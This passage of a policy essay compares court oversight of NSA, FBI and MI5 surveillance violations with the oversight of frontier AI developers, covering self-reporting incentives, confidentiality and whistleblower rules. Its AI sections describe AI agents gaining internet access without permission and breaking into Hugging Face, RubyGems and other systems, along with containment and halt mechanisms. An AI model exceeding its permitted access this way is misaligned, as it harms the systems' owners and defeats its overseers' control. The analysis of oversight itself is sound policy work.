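Wheeler saw this as permission for conduct that the NSA had refused to stop. She also objected that Collyer had given up her leverage too early. Two weeks before the NSA made its proposal, it was still looking for all the systems that held upstream data. A week after the proposal, the government reported that the NSA had mislabelled some of the data as coming from a different source, which had probably exposed it to prohibited searches. Collyer wrote that her approval did not excuse the earlier violations, but she imposed no penalty for them. She also let the NSA keep intelligence reports, transcripts and other records derived from the old data.

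These are fair criticisms of how Collyer dealt with the past. But for future collection, her remedy was better than the ban it replaced, which had depended on thousands of decisions by analysts, some of whom had to remember to exclude upstream data from each search. Under the new terms, most of the sensitive data was not in the database, so forgetting did less harm. Congress permanently banned "about" collection under Section 702 in 2024. Wheeler notes that this leaves a large gap, because the NSA can still look for mentions of a target in traffic it collects abroad under the 1981 presidential order.

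### Deleting what the agency should not have

A court can stop future violations and still leave an agency holding years of unlawfully collected data. Bates had an unusual means of dealing with such data, a US law that makes it a crime to use or disclose information from electronic surveillance if the person knows, or has reason to know, that the law did not authorise the surveillance.

In 2010 the government asked the judge to let it use internet data it had collected outside the court's orders. He refused where criminal law prohibited the use, because the court "simply lacks the power" to permit what Congress has forbidden. emptywheel's *NSA Reported a Section 702 Upstream Overcollection Incident in 2012* (2015) quotes the ruling and connects it to the NSA's later deletion of upstream data.

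After finding in 2011 that the NSA had misdescribed its upstream collection, Bates asked the government whether the same criminal prohibition applied to the old upstream data. The government argued that it did not, but in April 2012 it told him that the NSA had made a "corporate decision" to delete everything it could identify as upstream data from before 31 October 2011. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court wrote that September that the NSA had deleted the data, as far as was reasonably feasible, and had traced the intelligence reports that relied on it. If the NSA could not show that a report rested only on properly collected messages, it would tell recipients not to use the information without the NSA's permission.

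Bates therefore got the data deleted without ordering it or having to decide whether anyone had committed a crime. But his approach can let an agency keep more data if it labels that data badly. The NSA had stored some of the old data in places where it might no longer be able to tell which records came from upstream collection. Bates accepted that if the agency could not identify those records with reasonable effort, the criminal law did not cover them, since nobody would have reason to know where they came from.

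Congress weakened the threat in 2015 with a law that lets the court permit the use of information collected under deficient rules once the government has corrected those rules. Wheeler criticised Collyer for letting the NSA keep its derived records in 2017 without citing this exception or using the criminal law as Bates had.

### Findings that the law was broken

In October 2011 Bates ruled that the NSA's rules for handling bundles of messages violated the surveillance statute and the Constitution. The rules let the agency keep, for at least five years, thousands of Americans' messages that had no link to any target, and these stayed in the general database with no mark to warn the next analyst. Bates gave the government 30 days to correct the rules or stop that part of the collection, which the law allowed to continue in the meantime.

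The government submitted new rules on 31 October, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved them on 30 November. They required the NSA to put the bundles most likely to contain Americans' messages in a separate store, open only to specially trained analysts. Before using any message from a bundle, an analyst had to work out whether the sender and recipients were all in the United States, and then whether the message was to, from or about a target. If the message had nothing to do with a target but involved an American, the analyst could use it only to protect someone's life. The NSA would also normally delete upstream data after two years instead of five.

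As written, this dealt with most of Bates's objections, and the collection never stopped, but the fix held only partly. The NSA broke the ban on searches for Americans, and Collyer noted in 2017 that it had also trained no analysts to work with the separate store. Wheeler sees the lack of training as a sign that the agency did not take the restrictions seriously. It may instead mean that the bundles stayed untouched in the store until the NSA deleted them, which would have protected the people in them well enough.

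There is less doubt about another fault, a technical error that Brunner and colleagues say interfered with the sorting. Because of it, the NSA may have classified some bundles as belonging to users abroad when the users were probably in the United States. Any such bundles never reached the separate store. The government first told the court that the error could have affected about 1.3 per cent of upstream internet collection in the period, then corrected this to 3.7 per cent.

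Britain's best-known finding of illegality had even less effect on current surveillance. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal declared that MI5 had unlawfully held data from late 2014 to April 2019. It also found that, from late 2016, the Home Secretary had unlawfully approved warrants without making adequate inquiries into signs that something was wrong. But the tribunal did not quash the warrants, order MI5 to destroy the data or award compensation. It was concerned that going further would damage national security.

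MI5 had come under more practical pressure in 2019, when Lord Justice Fulford declared that its handling of this data was in effect in "special measures". He and his fellow judges would require more evidence than usual that MI5 was complying before they approved warrants. They could demand this because MI5 continually needed their approval. The tribunal had no such power over future warrants, and by the time it ruled, MI5 had been using revised arrangements for nearly four years.

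### Action against individuals

Judges have threatened to act against individuals more often than they have done so. In January 2009 Walton asked whether he should take action against the people responsible for the false reports about the alert list. In his March order he criticised the government at length but took no action against anyone.

After the Page case, the court did restrict individuals. In March 2020 Judge James Boasberg, who had succeeded Collyer as presiding judge, barred any FBI or Justice Department employee under disciplinary or criminal review over surveillance applications from preparing or checking new ones until the review ended. In January 2021, in his other role as an ordinary federal trial judge, Boasberg sentenced the FBI lawyer to a year's probation and 400 hours of community service for altering an email. Nobody else was convicted over the applications.

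In the agent X case, the High Court judges postponed deciding on contempt in July 2025, when they still had no reliable account of who at MI5 had known what. They at least avoided clearing anyone based on inquiries they did not trust.

The lawyer's conviction is exceptional because he had left an altered document as evidence. The alert-list reports passed between several teams that misunderstood one another, so it would have been hard to show that any one person had been more than careless. If courts punished careless errors harshly, staff might also stop admitting them. But if only people who leave written proof of deceit are punished, an institution can mislead a court for years while its staff have little to fear.

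### The FBI's new search rules

The FBI's redesign of its search system is the fix with the most published evidence. The main changes began in the summer of 2021. Before then, some FBI systems searched Section 702 data by default, so staff often searched it without meaning to. After the redesign, staff had to choose to include it.

Collyer had made the same point about the NSA in 2017, when she wrote that its tools would have been better designed if analysts had to opt in to searching upstream data. The FBI did not change its own default until four years later.

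The FBI also required a lawyer's approval for batch jobs of 100 or more search terms, and later for batch jobs of any size. Staff had to write down a reason before reading what a search had found about an American, and searches involving politicians or journalists needed approval from senior officials. In April 2022 the court warned that if these measures did not work, it might have to limit how many FBI employees could see the raw data. Two years later Congress required advance approval from a supervisor or lawyer for almost every search about an American.

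The Record gives the number of searches for 2021 to 2023, and ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* gives it for later years. The violation rates come from the Justice Department's reviews.

| Year | FBI searches about Americans | Share of reviewed searches that broke the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | About 9.4% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | – |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Under 1%, for the year from April 2024 |
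| 2025 | 7,413 | – |

Most of the improvement came from searching less rather than more carefully. Between 2021 and 2022, the number of searches fell by a factor of about 25 and the violation rate by a factor of about three. If the reviewed searches were typical, the number of improper searches fell by a factor of roughly 75. The reviewed searches were not a random sample, so this figure indicates only the scale of the drop.

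The 2021 total also exaggerates the change. It included large batch jobs covering about 1.9 million search terms for possible victims of foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure. Without those jobs, the total would have been roughly a million, and the fall to 119,383 would still have been nearly 90 per cent.

The approval requirement is a more likely cause of the further fall in 2024 than the ban that year on FBI searches of the data solely for evidence of a crime. ExecutiveGov points to the law that imposed the ban, but the ban probably accounts for little of the fall because the FBI had reported very few such searches. Some staff may also have decided that a legitimate search was not worth the paperwork, which would improve the figures but hinder the FBI's work.

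The number of searches then rose by about a third in 2025, which might suggest that the effect was wearing off. But The Record also reports that the share of searches that found anything fell from 38 to 28 per cent. Multiplying the two gives the number of searches that returned some information:

- 2024: 5,518 × 0.38 ≈ 2,100
- 2025: 7,413 × 0.28 ≈ 2,080

The FBI therefore obtained information about Americans through these searches about as often in 2025 as in 2024. The percentages are approximate, so there could have been a small rise or fall, but they show no sign of a return to the FBI's earlier practices.

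All of these figures come from the executive branch, not the court. The FBI's systems counted the searches, ODNI published the totals, and Justice Department lawyers calculated the violation rates from logs that the FBI sent them. The FBI's own auditors found a similar improvement. None of the figures includes the searches that staff ran with the unrecorded filter tool. Still, a fall this large is very unlikely to be a counting error, and the redesign seems to have worked for the searches that the system recorded.

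### The phone records the NSA could not sort

A more drastic remedy was less successful in the NSA's last phone-records programme. When Congress ended bulk collection in 2015, it left the records with the phone companies. The NSA could request records linked to an approved number, including those of its contacts' contacts. In 2017 the agency still received about 534 million records, though it had only 40 targets.

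In early 2018 NSA analysts noticed irregularities in the data. Companies had been sending records that the agency had no right to receive and could not separate from the rest. On 23 May the agency began deleting all the records it had received since 2015. It announced the deletion five weeks later and said it had dealt with the root cause.

In October 2018 the NSA again received records it was not entitled to. The public learned of this in June 2019 from documents that the American Civil Liberties Union had obtained through a lawsuit. By then the agency had suspended the programme, and the law that authorised it expired in March 2020.

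Deleting the records protected the people in them but did not address the phone companies' mistakes. The NSA could check what the companies sent but did not control how they prepared it, so it could not easily promise that the fault would not recur. The problem was also technically difficult, and solving it offered very little benefit. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, found in 2020 that the programme had cost about $100 million over four years and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

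### Whether stopping seemed too costly

In 2009, Walton wrote that the NSA's rules for the phone records had "never functioned effectively" and that he no longer had confidence in the government's compliance. But he decided that ending the collection "would not be prudent", because the government had repeatedly told him the program was vital to national security.

That left Walton in a weak position, because the claim that the programme was vital came from the same officials whose account of it had just proved false, and there was no opposing party to dispute it. He evidently had doubts, since he asked the FBI's director for sworn evidence. In 2014 the Oversight Board reviewed the programme with access to classified material and could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism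 investigation. Walton could not have known that in 2009, but stopping the collection was probably much less risky than he had to assume.

Bates had better information about the cost in 2011. Upstream collection supplied about 9 per cent of the NSA's internet messages under Section 702, and the NSA could already identify about 40 per cent of that as single messages. The disputed part was therefore the remaining 60 per cent:

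0.09 × 0.60 = 0.054, or about 5.4 per cent

When he weighed national security against privacy, he wrote that the security interest had to be assessed with these figures in mind. The small share of collection at stake probably helps explain why this was the court's firmest constitutional ruling against the NSA. But share of volume is a crude measure of value, because one message can matter more than a million others, and the government maintained that it could obtain some important messages only this way.

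The three kinds of collection that the NSA gave up fit the same pattern. "About" collection was part of that 9 per cent, the agency had another source for much of its internet data, and the last phone-records programme had produced almost nothing new. Officials value the FBI's searches of Section 702 data highly, and those searches continued through four years of rulings that they broke the rules on a large scale. This suggests that the courts and the government ended programmes when little useful intelligence would be lost, rather than when the violations were worst.

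Defenders of the courts can read the same history as a success for gradual pressure. A judge can shut down a programme only once, and an agency that expects to lose the whole programme has more reason to hide the next problem. Gradual pressure also spared the judges from having to guess how many lives might depend on a programme. Walton's restriction forced the NSA to examine its whole system, and the agency's compliance staff had quadrupled by 2013. Bates's 30-day deadline produced better rules on time. Collyer's decision to postpone a signature had a more lasting effect than the outright ban of 2011.

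This is persuasive about particular repairs, but the pressure worked slowly. The court ruled on upstream collection in 2011, and another remedy was needed in 2017. The FBI changed its search default almost three years after the court first ruled against its procedures. The court was also not the only source of pressure for that change. Justice Department auditors kept finding violations, and Congress had to decide by the end of 2023 whether to renew Section 702, which gave the FBI a powerful reason to have better figures by then. Meanwhile, staff kept running improper searches about large numbers of Americans, who had no say in how long the court should wait for repairs.

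The record of repairs is more consistent than the record of sanctions. Retraining and warnings to analysts often failed, sometimes within weeks. Changes that removed the data, or that made the lawful choice the default, lasted longer. Walton's requirement that the NSA test each repair and swear that it worked was sensible, because several earlier repairs had failed without anyone noticing.

### OpenAI's pause

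No court approves frontier training, so no judge can postpone approval as Collyer did. California can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but the law does not provide for stopping a training run. The EU's AI Office can require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but this would have little effect on an internal prototype the company never meant to sell. Developers that have stopped work after an incident have mostly done so by choice.

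OpenAI's first suspension of its cybersecurity tests in the Hugging Face case failed. It restarted the tests in July 2026, two days after taking the compromised internal service offline, and agents were on the internet again the next day. As with the NSA's 2008 software change, the organisation fixed the fault it had found and resumed before it knew whether there were others.

The company's next pause was much broader. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also prepare a safety case, a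 written argument from evidence that a model is safe enough. The model must pass one review before employees use it and another before release.

OpenAI went further than Walton's order of March 2009 in one respect. It stopped the training itself, whereas the order restricted only the NSA's searches and let the agency keep collecting. Removing live internet access is also the kind of fix that has lasted best at the agencies, because it does not depend on a model or an employee following an instruction each time.

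But the pause lasted 11 days, compared with six months for Walton's restriction, and OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough. The NSA had to give a judge a list of further violations and a sworn statement about its tests before it could return to normal. OpenAI may have been just as careful, but it had a strong commercial reason to finish quickly, and no outsider could have kept the training stopped if the evidence was poor.

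Unlike a judge, the company also bears the cost of stopping. Walton worried about a danger to the public that he could not measure, whereas OpenAI knows roughly what an idle computing cluster costs each day and that its competitors may still be training. A voluntary pause is therefore more impressive, but also less likely when the warning signs are ambiguous, as they were in May and June.

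## Leniency, confidentiality and publicity

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in 2026 although no American law required it. An overseer can't count on every organisation to do the same, because one that reports honestly may lose money, customers or a programme it values. Governments can lower that risk by reducing the penalty for violations that an organisation reports itself, or by keeping its reports confidential. They can also make silence riskier by publishing what they learn and protecting employees who speak up.

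### When reporting pays

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement, in which people weigh the penalty for breaking a rule against the chance of being caught. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities discover a violation nobody has reported, *F* the penalty if they do, and *r* the penalty for someone who reports. A rational violator who cares only about the average cost will report if

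*r* < *p* × *F*

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Suppose a developer has committed a violation that would bring the maximum fine, and it puts the chance of discovery at 5 per cent. The average cost of keeping quiet is then

0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000

The developer will report only if doing so costs less than $50,000. If the state charged self-reporters the full $1 million, reporting would never be cheaper than staying silent.

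Leniency of this kind need not encourage violations. Suppose 100 developers each commit one. If none reports it, the state discovers about five violations and collects $5 million in fines. If the state instead charges self-reporters $49,000 each, all 100 report and it collects $4.9 million. A developer expects to pay about the same in both cases, so breaking the rule is hardly more attractive, but the state learns of 100 violations instead of five.

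Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of self-reporting. The authorities save money because they don't have to detect the people who report, and those people pay a smaller, certain penalty instead of risking a larger one. But the authorities have to keep looking for everyone else, because if the chance of discovery fell to 1 per cent, a developer would report only if reporting cost less than $10,000.

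The table shows how this threshold changes with the fine and the chance of discovery. New York's maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Largest fine | Threshold at a 5% chance of discovery | Threshold at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | $50,000 | $500,000 |
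| New York, repeat violation, $3 million | $150,000 | $1.5 million |
| EU, for a turnover of €20 billion, €600 million | €30 million | €300 million |

For a large company, the fine may matter less than the loss of business. Suppose that reporting an incident brings no fine but loses the developer a $10 million contract, and that being found out would cost it the same contract plus a $1 million fine. Reporting pays only if

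$10 million < *p* × $11 million

which means that the chance of discovery has to exceed 91 per cent. If customers dislike concealment more than they dislike the incident, so that being found out would lose the company $30 million in business, the chance has to exceed only about 32 per cent.

The model fits OpenAI's statement of July 2026 fairly well, since Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, so discovery was likely. It fits Anthropic's disclosure nine days later less well, because the victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. The company may have expected someone to find out eventually, thought candour would help its reputation, or believed it ought to tell the victims.

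The model also assumes that violators know what they have done. When the Justice Department audited every FBI query labelled as concerning an American, the chance of discovery was close to 100 per cent, but FBI offices still reported only four of the 131 known violations. An employee who has not noticed a typing error won't report it, whatever the penalty. Fines would also make little sense for an intelligence agency, because they would mostly move public money from one account to another. An agency has more to fear from embarrassment, closer supervision or the loss of a programme.

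### Whether self-reporters behave better

Much of the evidence on leniency comes from pollution regulation. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced a policy of reducing fines for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) explains that an EPA fine has two components. The "gravity" component reflects how serious the violation was, and the other takes back what the company gained by breaking the rule. The policy reduces only the gravity component, so a company can't save money by polluting for years and then confessing.

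Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators had taken the self-reports as a sign of effective self-policing and moved their enforcement effort elsewhere, and the results suggested that the companies deserved the reduced scrutiny.

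In an earlier version of the research, from 2008, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of improvement at facilities with clean records, measured by fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found no such evidence at facilities with a history of problems. A regulator that relaxes its checks on every company that confesses will therefore be too lenient with some of the companies that most need checking.

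Companies also choose whether to join a voluntary programme, and those already trying to improve may be more likely to join. Self-reporting may therefore result from better management rather than cause it. Compulsory reports reveal even less about how well an organisation is managed, because badly run agencies have to file them too. Self-reports are the strongest evidence of commitment to the rules when they come from volunteers with clean records, but American officials presented the NSA's self-reports as proof of its commitment.

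*Big Field, Small Potatoes* compared the violations that companies reported themselves with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. It concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, more likely to involve missing paperwork and less likely to involve emissions. Companies may find paperwork errors more easily, or they may keep quiet about the violations that would hurt them most.

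Inspections seem to encourage self-reporting, as the economic model would predict. *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel 2008) used data on the same EPA policy and found that companies were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement or if they received immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Leniency and enforcement therefore work together, because a company that does not expect to be caught has little reason to seek a reduced penalty.

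### The argument for confidential reports

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company noticed and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that the same details could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when. The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or an advantage for competitors.

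The argument for confidentiality has four steps:

1. Candid reports contain facts that outsiders can use against the organisation.
2. An organisation that expects outsiders to read its reports will report later, or say less.
3. If only the overseer can read them, the organisation will report earlier and more fully.
4. The overseer can put the information to good enough use without outside readers.

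Reports do contain damaging facts. OpenAI's August account showed that its staff had dealt with an alert about the agents' message board two weeks before the intrusion, which would interest anyone suing the company. A company's lawyers would probably remove such details from a document they knew the public would read.

The surveillance record is a good test of whether confidentiality makes reports prompt and complete, because few organisations could ask for more of it. American agencies reported to a court that sat in secret, in classified documents that almost no victim could use in a lawsuit. But the NSA took about ten months to tell the court how common its prohibited searches were, and its description of the alert list was false for more than two years. MI5 also reported confidentially, and was at least 13 months late.

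Defenders of confidentiality can reply that the agencies might have behaved even worse if their reports had been public. They might have written vaguer notices or looked less hard for violations that newspapers would then print. This can't be tested directly, but the prohibited searches provide a little evidence. They took place in 2015 and 2016, when the NSA could expect the government to publish any major ruling about them. The NSA still did not report the searches promptly, and the prospect of publication could even have caused some of the delay.

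The record therefore shows only that confidentiality was not enough. It could not have corrected the alert-list reports, because the people who wrote them did not know the truth. It also did not protect an agency from the judge, whom the agency had most reason to fear. Even a secret report went straight to the judge, and Walton could restrict the NSA's searches and Collyer could withhold her approval.

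American aviation deals with this problem by sending some reports to a body that cannot punish anyone. Pilots can describe their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which removes their names before passing on the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will normally waive the penalty. The programme does not protect people who report crimes or accidents, and the regulator can't learn from it which airline keeps breaking the rules, so ordinary enforcement is still needed.

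The argument's weakest claim is that outside readers are unnecessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum reports that this sharing has already led to concrete improvements. But Anthropic began reviewing its own tests only after OpenAI's public statement, and there is no public sign that it had been warned privately before then.

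Some details, such as an unrepaired software flaw, should stay secret for a while. A developer can delay or remove those details but should still disclose that the incident happened.

### What publicity changed after 2013

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 exposed a phone-records programme that, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), had existed in secret for nearly a decade. Once it was public, the ACLU could challenge it in an ordinary court, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the law did not authorise it. Congress ended bulk collection the following month. None of this depended on the NSA reporting a violation, because the secret court overseeing the programme had accepted it as lawful.

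After the leaks, the court moved towards publishing its opinions on the phone records and told the Justice Department to propose redactions. The department wanted to keep one ruling, from February 2013, entirely secret, as Techdirt's *Feds* (2013) reported.

Congress turned some of this openness into law in 2015. The Director of National Intelligence must now review every surveillance court opinion that contains a significant interpretation of law, and publish as much of it as practicable. The same law provided for outside lawyers to argue before the court. According to a report by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), these lawyers must now take part in every annual Section 702 certification, and members of Congress may attend the court's proceedings, within limits.

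These reforms address different weaknesses. An outside lawyer can tell a judge, before a ruling, that the government has misread the law. Publication lets thousands of other people look for the same mistake afterwards and notice when a later opinion contradicts an earlier one. Neither reform gives anyone access to the agency's logs, so both can miss an unrecorded search.

The duty to publish did little for older rulings. The Intercept (2016) reported a Brennan Center finding that 25 to 30 significant opinions and orders from 2003 to 2013 were still classified. The ACLU argued that the First Amendment gave the public a right to see the court's opinions, with only the necessary redactions. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021 (ACLU, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear First Amendment Challenge*). The Justice Department argued that only the executive branch could release the opinions,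 because they were classified. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, thought the Supreme Court should have taken the case and was sceptical of the government's argument (Reason, *Secret Surveillance Warrants Remain Secret*).

Records of individual violations are even harder to obtain. In a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, Judge Boasberg ordered the Justice Department on 18 March 2026 to hand over records of FBI violations of Section 702. The Cato Institute (2026), the libertarian think tank that brought the case, reported that the FBI had until 10 April to process 28 pages. The government still withheld 14 pages in full.

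Publicity clearly affected what Congress and ordinary courts did, but it is much harder to show that publicity made agencies report sooner. The NSA's delay in reporting the prohibited searches came after the 2015 reforms. The FBI's better query figures followed several embarrassing publications, but also new software, new approval rules and an approaching renewal vote.

### The opinion withheld in 2026

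On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court approved another year of collection under Section 702, in an opinion that the government has not released. The public learned of the ruling on 9 April, when *The New York Times* reported that the judge had objected to tools that analysts use to process messages. The American Prospect (2026) noted that without the press, nobody outside government would have known that collection could continue until March 2027.

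The judge apparently had the same concern that arose over the FBI's unrecorded filter tool in 2024. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), which relies on press reports, the NSA and CIA were using similar tools. This time the Justice Department seems to have approved the FBI's tool. If the reports are right, all three agencies' published counts of searches about Americans in 2025 are incomplete. The department's lawyers would also have accepted a practice that a judge then found objectionable, which is a different problem from failing to notice it.

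Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee and a longstanding critic of Section 702, has read the opinion. In an open letter to colleagues on 3 June, Wyden (2026) wrote that the opinion "describes serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. He put the details in a classified letter that senators could read in a secure office. Wyden wanted to change the law, so he had a reason to stress the worst parts, and outsiders could not check his description against the text.

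He had tried to get the opinion released before Congress voted. At the end of April, the committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, and its senior Democrat, Mark Warner, wrote to the Director of National Intelligence and the acting Attorney General that they expected publication within 15 days. The administration ignored the request, according to the *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*, issued by Sen. Ron Wyden's office. The statement added that federal law required declassification within 180 days regardless.

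Baratta (2026) pointed out in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that this period ended on 13 September. A year earlier, the government met the same deadline with two days to spare when ODNI (2025) released a redacted version of the court's 18 March 2025 opinion on 12 September. That opinion revealed the FBI's first filter tool, so the government was evidently able to publish a ruling on this kind of subject without exposing too much.

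Wyden and another Democratic senator, Adam Schiff, then demanded an explanation by 6 November and the names of the officials responsible, according to *Senators* (2026), a VPNLab.io summary of reporting by *WIRED*. In late October, Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued for the opinion on 24 November after ODNI failed to respond to EPIC's October request. EPIC called the ruling "the only legal document keeping the surveillance program alive".

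The government may have a security reason for the delay, such as a description of tools that analysts still use. But the economic model offers a simpler explanation. Discovery is certain because everyone can see that the deadline has passed, but the law sets no penalty for missing it. The government faces some criticism and a lawsuit that may take years, whereas publication could have lost it votes in Congress.

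Section 702 had meanwhile lapsed on 12 June. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still obey the existing orders and that the surveillance court keeps its authority over them. Once the orders expire, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. Cotton and Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote in June that the administration should draft an executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap.

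In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA's director asked Congress to restore Section 702. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress sat in January. Sledge reported that Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed renewal in that period without major reforms, above all a warrant requirement. On 18 November, Congress had still not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December. Lawmakers with access to the classified opinion could consider it, but their voters could not judge how they did so.

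### What happens to a report about AI

California's rules for AI incidents look rather like the surveillance system before 2013. SB 53 exempts a developer's report to the Office of Emergency Services from the state's public-records law. The office or the Attorney General may share such reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The office can also receive incident reports from the public, a source the surveillance court never had.

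From January 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents, aggregated and anonymized. Because only a handful of companies train frontier models, a detailed description of an unusual incident would probably identify the developer, while a description vague enough to prevent that may teach other companies very little. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way of producing evidence about AI risks to guide future policy, but outside researchers can use that evidence only if the summaries contain more than totals.

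SB 53 allows fines against large developers that fail to report an incident, make forbidden false statements, fail to publish required documents or break their own safety frameworks. Only the Attorney General can sue for these fines. The law does not guarantee a lower fine for a developer that reports itself, although the amount must depend on the violation's severity. A developer whose incident report reveals a breach of its own framework could therefore be supplying evidence against itself. The Attorney General could ease this problem without new legislation by announcing that prompt self-reporting will count in a developer's favour.

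In the EU, developers report to the AI Office, whose staff must not disclose trade secrets or other confidential information. The Act's much higher fines give companies a stronger reason to report violations they expect the office to discover but also, unless the office rewards reporting, a stronger reason to hide those they think it will miss. At a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the company with a €20 billion turnover would still prefer to stay silent if reporting would cost it more than €30 million.

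### Employees who speak up

A company's chance of being caught depends partly on its own staff. An engineer who sees an agent using the internet without permission may be the only person who can tell a regulator, because outsiders can't read the logs. If protecting employees raised the chance of discovery from 5 to 50 per cent, the reporting threshold in California would rise from $50,000 to $500,000 without any change in the fine.

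SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and tell their directors about the reports at least quarterly. Measures like these might have helped the OpenAI team that saw the first forbidden internet access in May.

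However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude an infrastructure engineer who notices something odd. It does not cover contractors, although Snowden was a contractor and about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's feedback platforms. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

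Other California law protects employees more generally if they report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. But an escape that hurts nobody may be legal, so an employee who reports one could fall outside both protections. The EU's whistleblower rules cover a wider range of people, including contractors, though they too apply to breaches of the law. In both places, the definition of a reportable incident therefore affects what the company must disclose and can determine whether an employee who discloses an incident is safe from dismissal.

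### The planned federal channel

In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how developers should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Separately, the guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA creates ways for companies to share information about control incidents and near-misses with those agencies. The agencies also ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and look for the root cause before they restart a system.

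These arrangements would give federal officials far more information than they have now, but it is unclear who else would see it. Michael's department is also a customer of AI companies, so a developer might worry that it would lose a contract if it reported an incident frankly. The department has its own reason not to publicise a failure in a system it has bought. A public summary, or a copy of each report for an agency that does not buy the products, would make it harder for the developer and the department to keep an incident quiet.

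GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommended in 2026 that reporting rules cover near-misses and that governments find ways to encourage candid, early reports, according to Hoefer. The two proposals depend on each other. Near-misses are the easiest events for a company to keep to itself, because no victim will complain. A duty to report them will therefore achieve little if a candid report mainly creates legal trouble.

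The 2022 federal law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure offers one possible solution. It exempts companies' reports from public-records requests, keeps them out of court and generally prevents regulators from basing enforcement on information they obtained only through a report. It does not protect the underlying facts, so a victim can still sue using the company's logs or an employee's testimony. Similar rules for AI would let an engineer report honestly that a team had seen a warning in May, without letting the company escape responsibility for ignoring it.

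## How far the comparison with AI developers holds

The surveillance record is useful to AI regulators only if developers resemble intelligence agencies in the ways that matter. The case for using it is an argument from analogy, and it rests on three claims:

1. The overseer depends on the organisation it oversees for most of the facts.
2. The causes of the agencies' late and inaccurate reports also exist at AI developers.
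3. Developers and their regulators can adopt the measures that worked at the agencies.

A regulator who accepts the claims about dependence and causes should expect developers' reports to go wrong in ways already seen in the agencies' reports. Knowing this would be useful even if none of the agencies' remedies suited a private company.

### Victims who can speak

There is good evidence that overseers depend on developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after a model breaks out.

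A person under surveillance almost never finds out, but a company whose systems an AI agent has broken into may well notice, as Hugging Face did. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, lists independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators, along with the AI firms, among those who revealed the recent incidents. The surveillance court has had very little such help from outsiders.

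This is a serious objection, but noticing an intrusion is easier than working out who caused it. Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI's models had broken into its systems until OpenAI told it. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that independent researchers traced the May 2026 attack on RubyGems to OpenAI's agents only months later. Some victims notice nothing, as happened in Anthropic's test intrusions. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer, which would make victims' reports much more useful.

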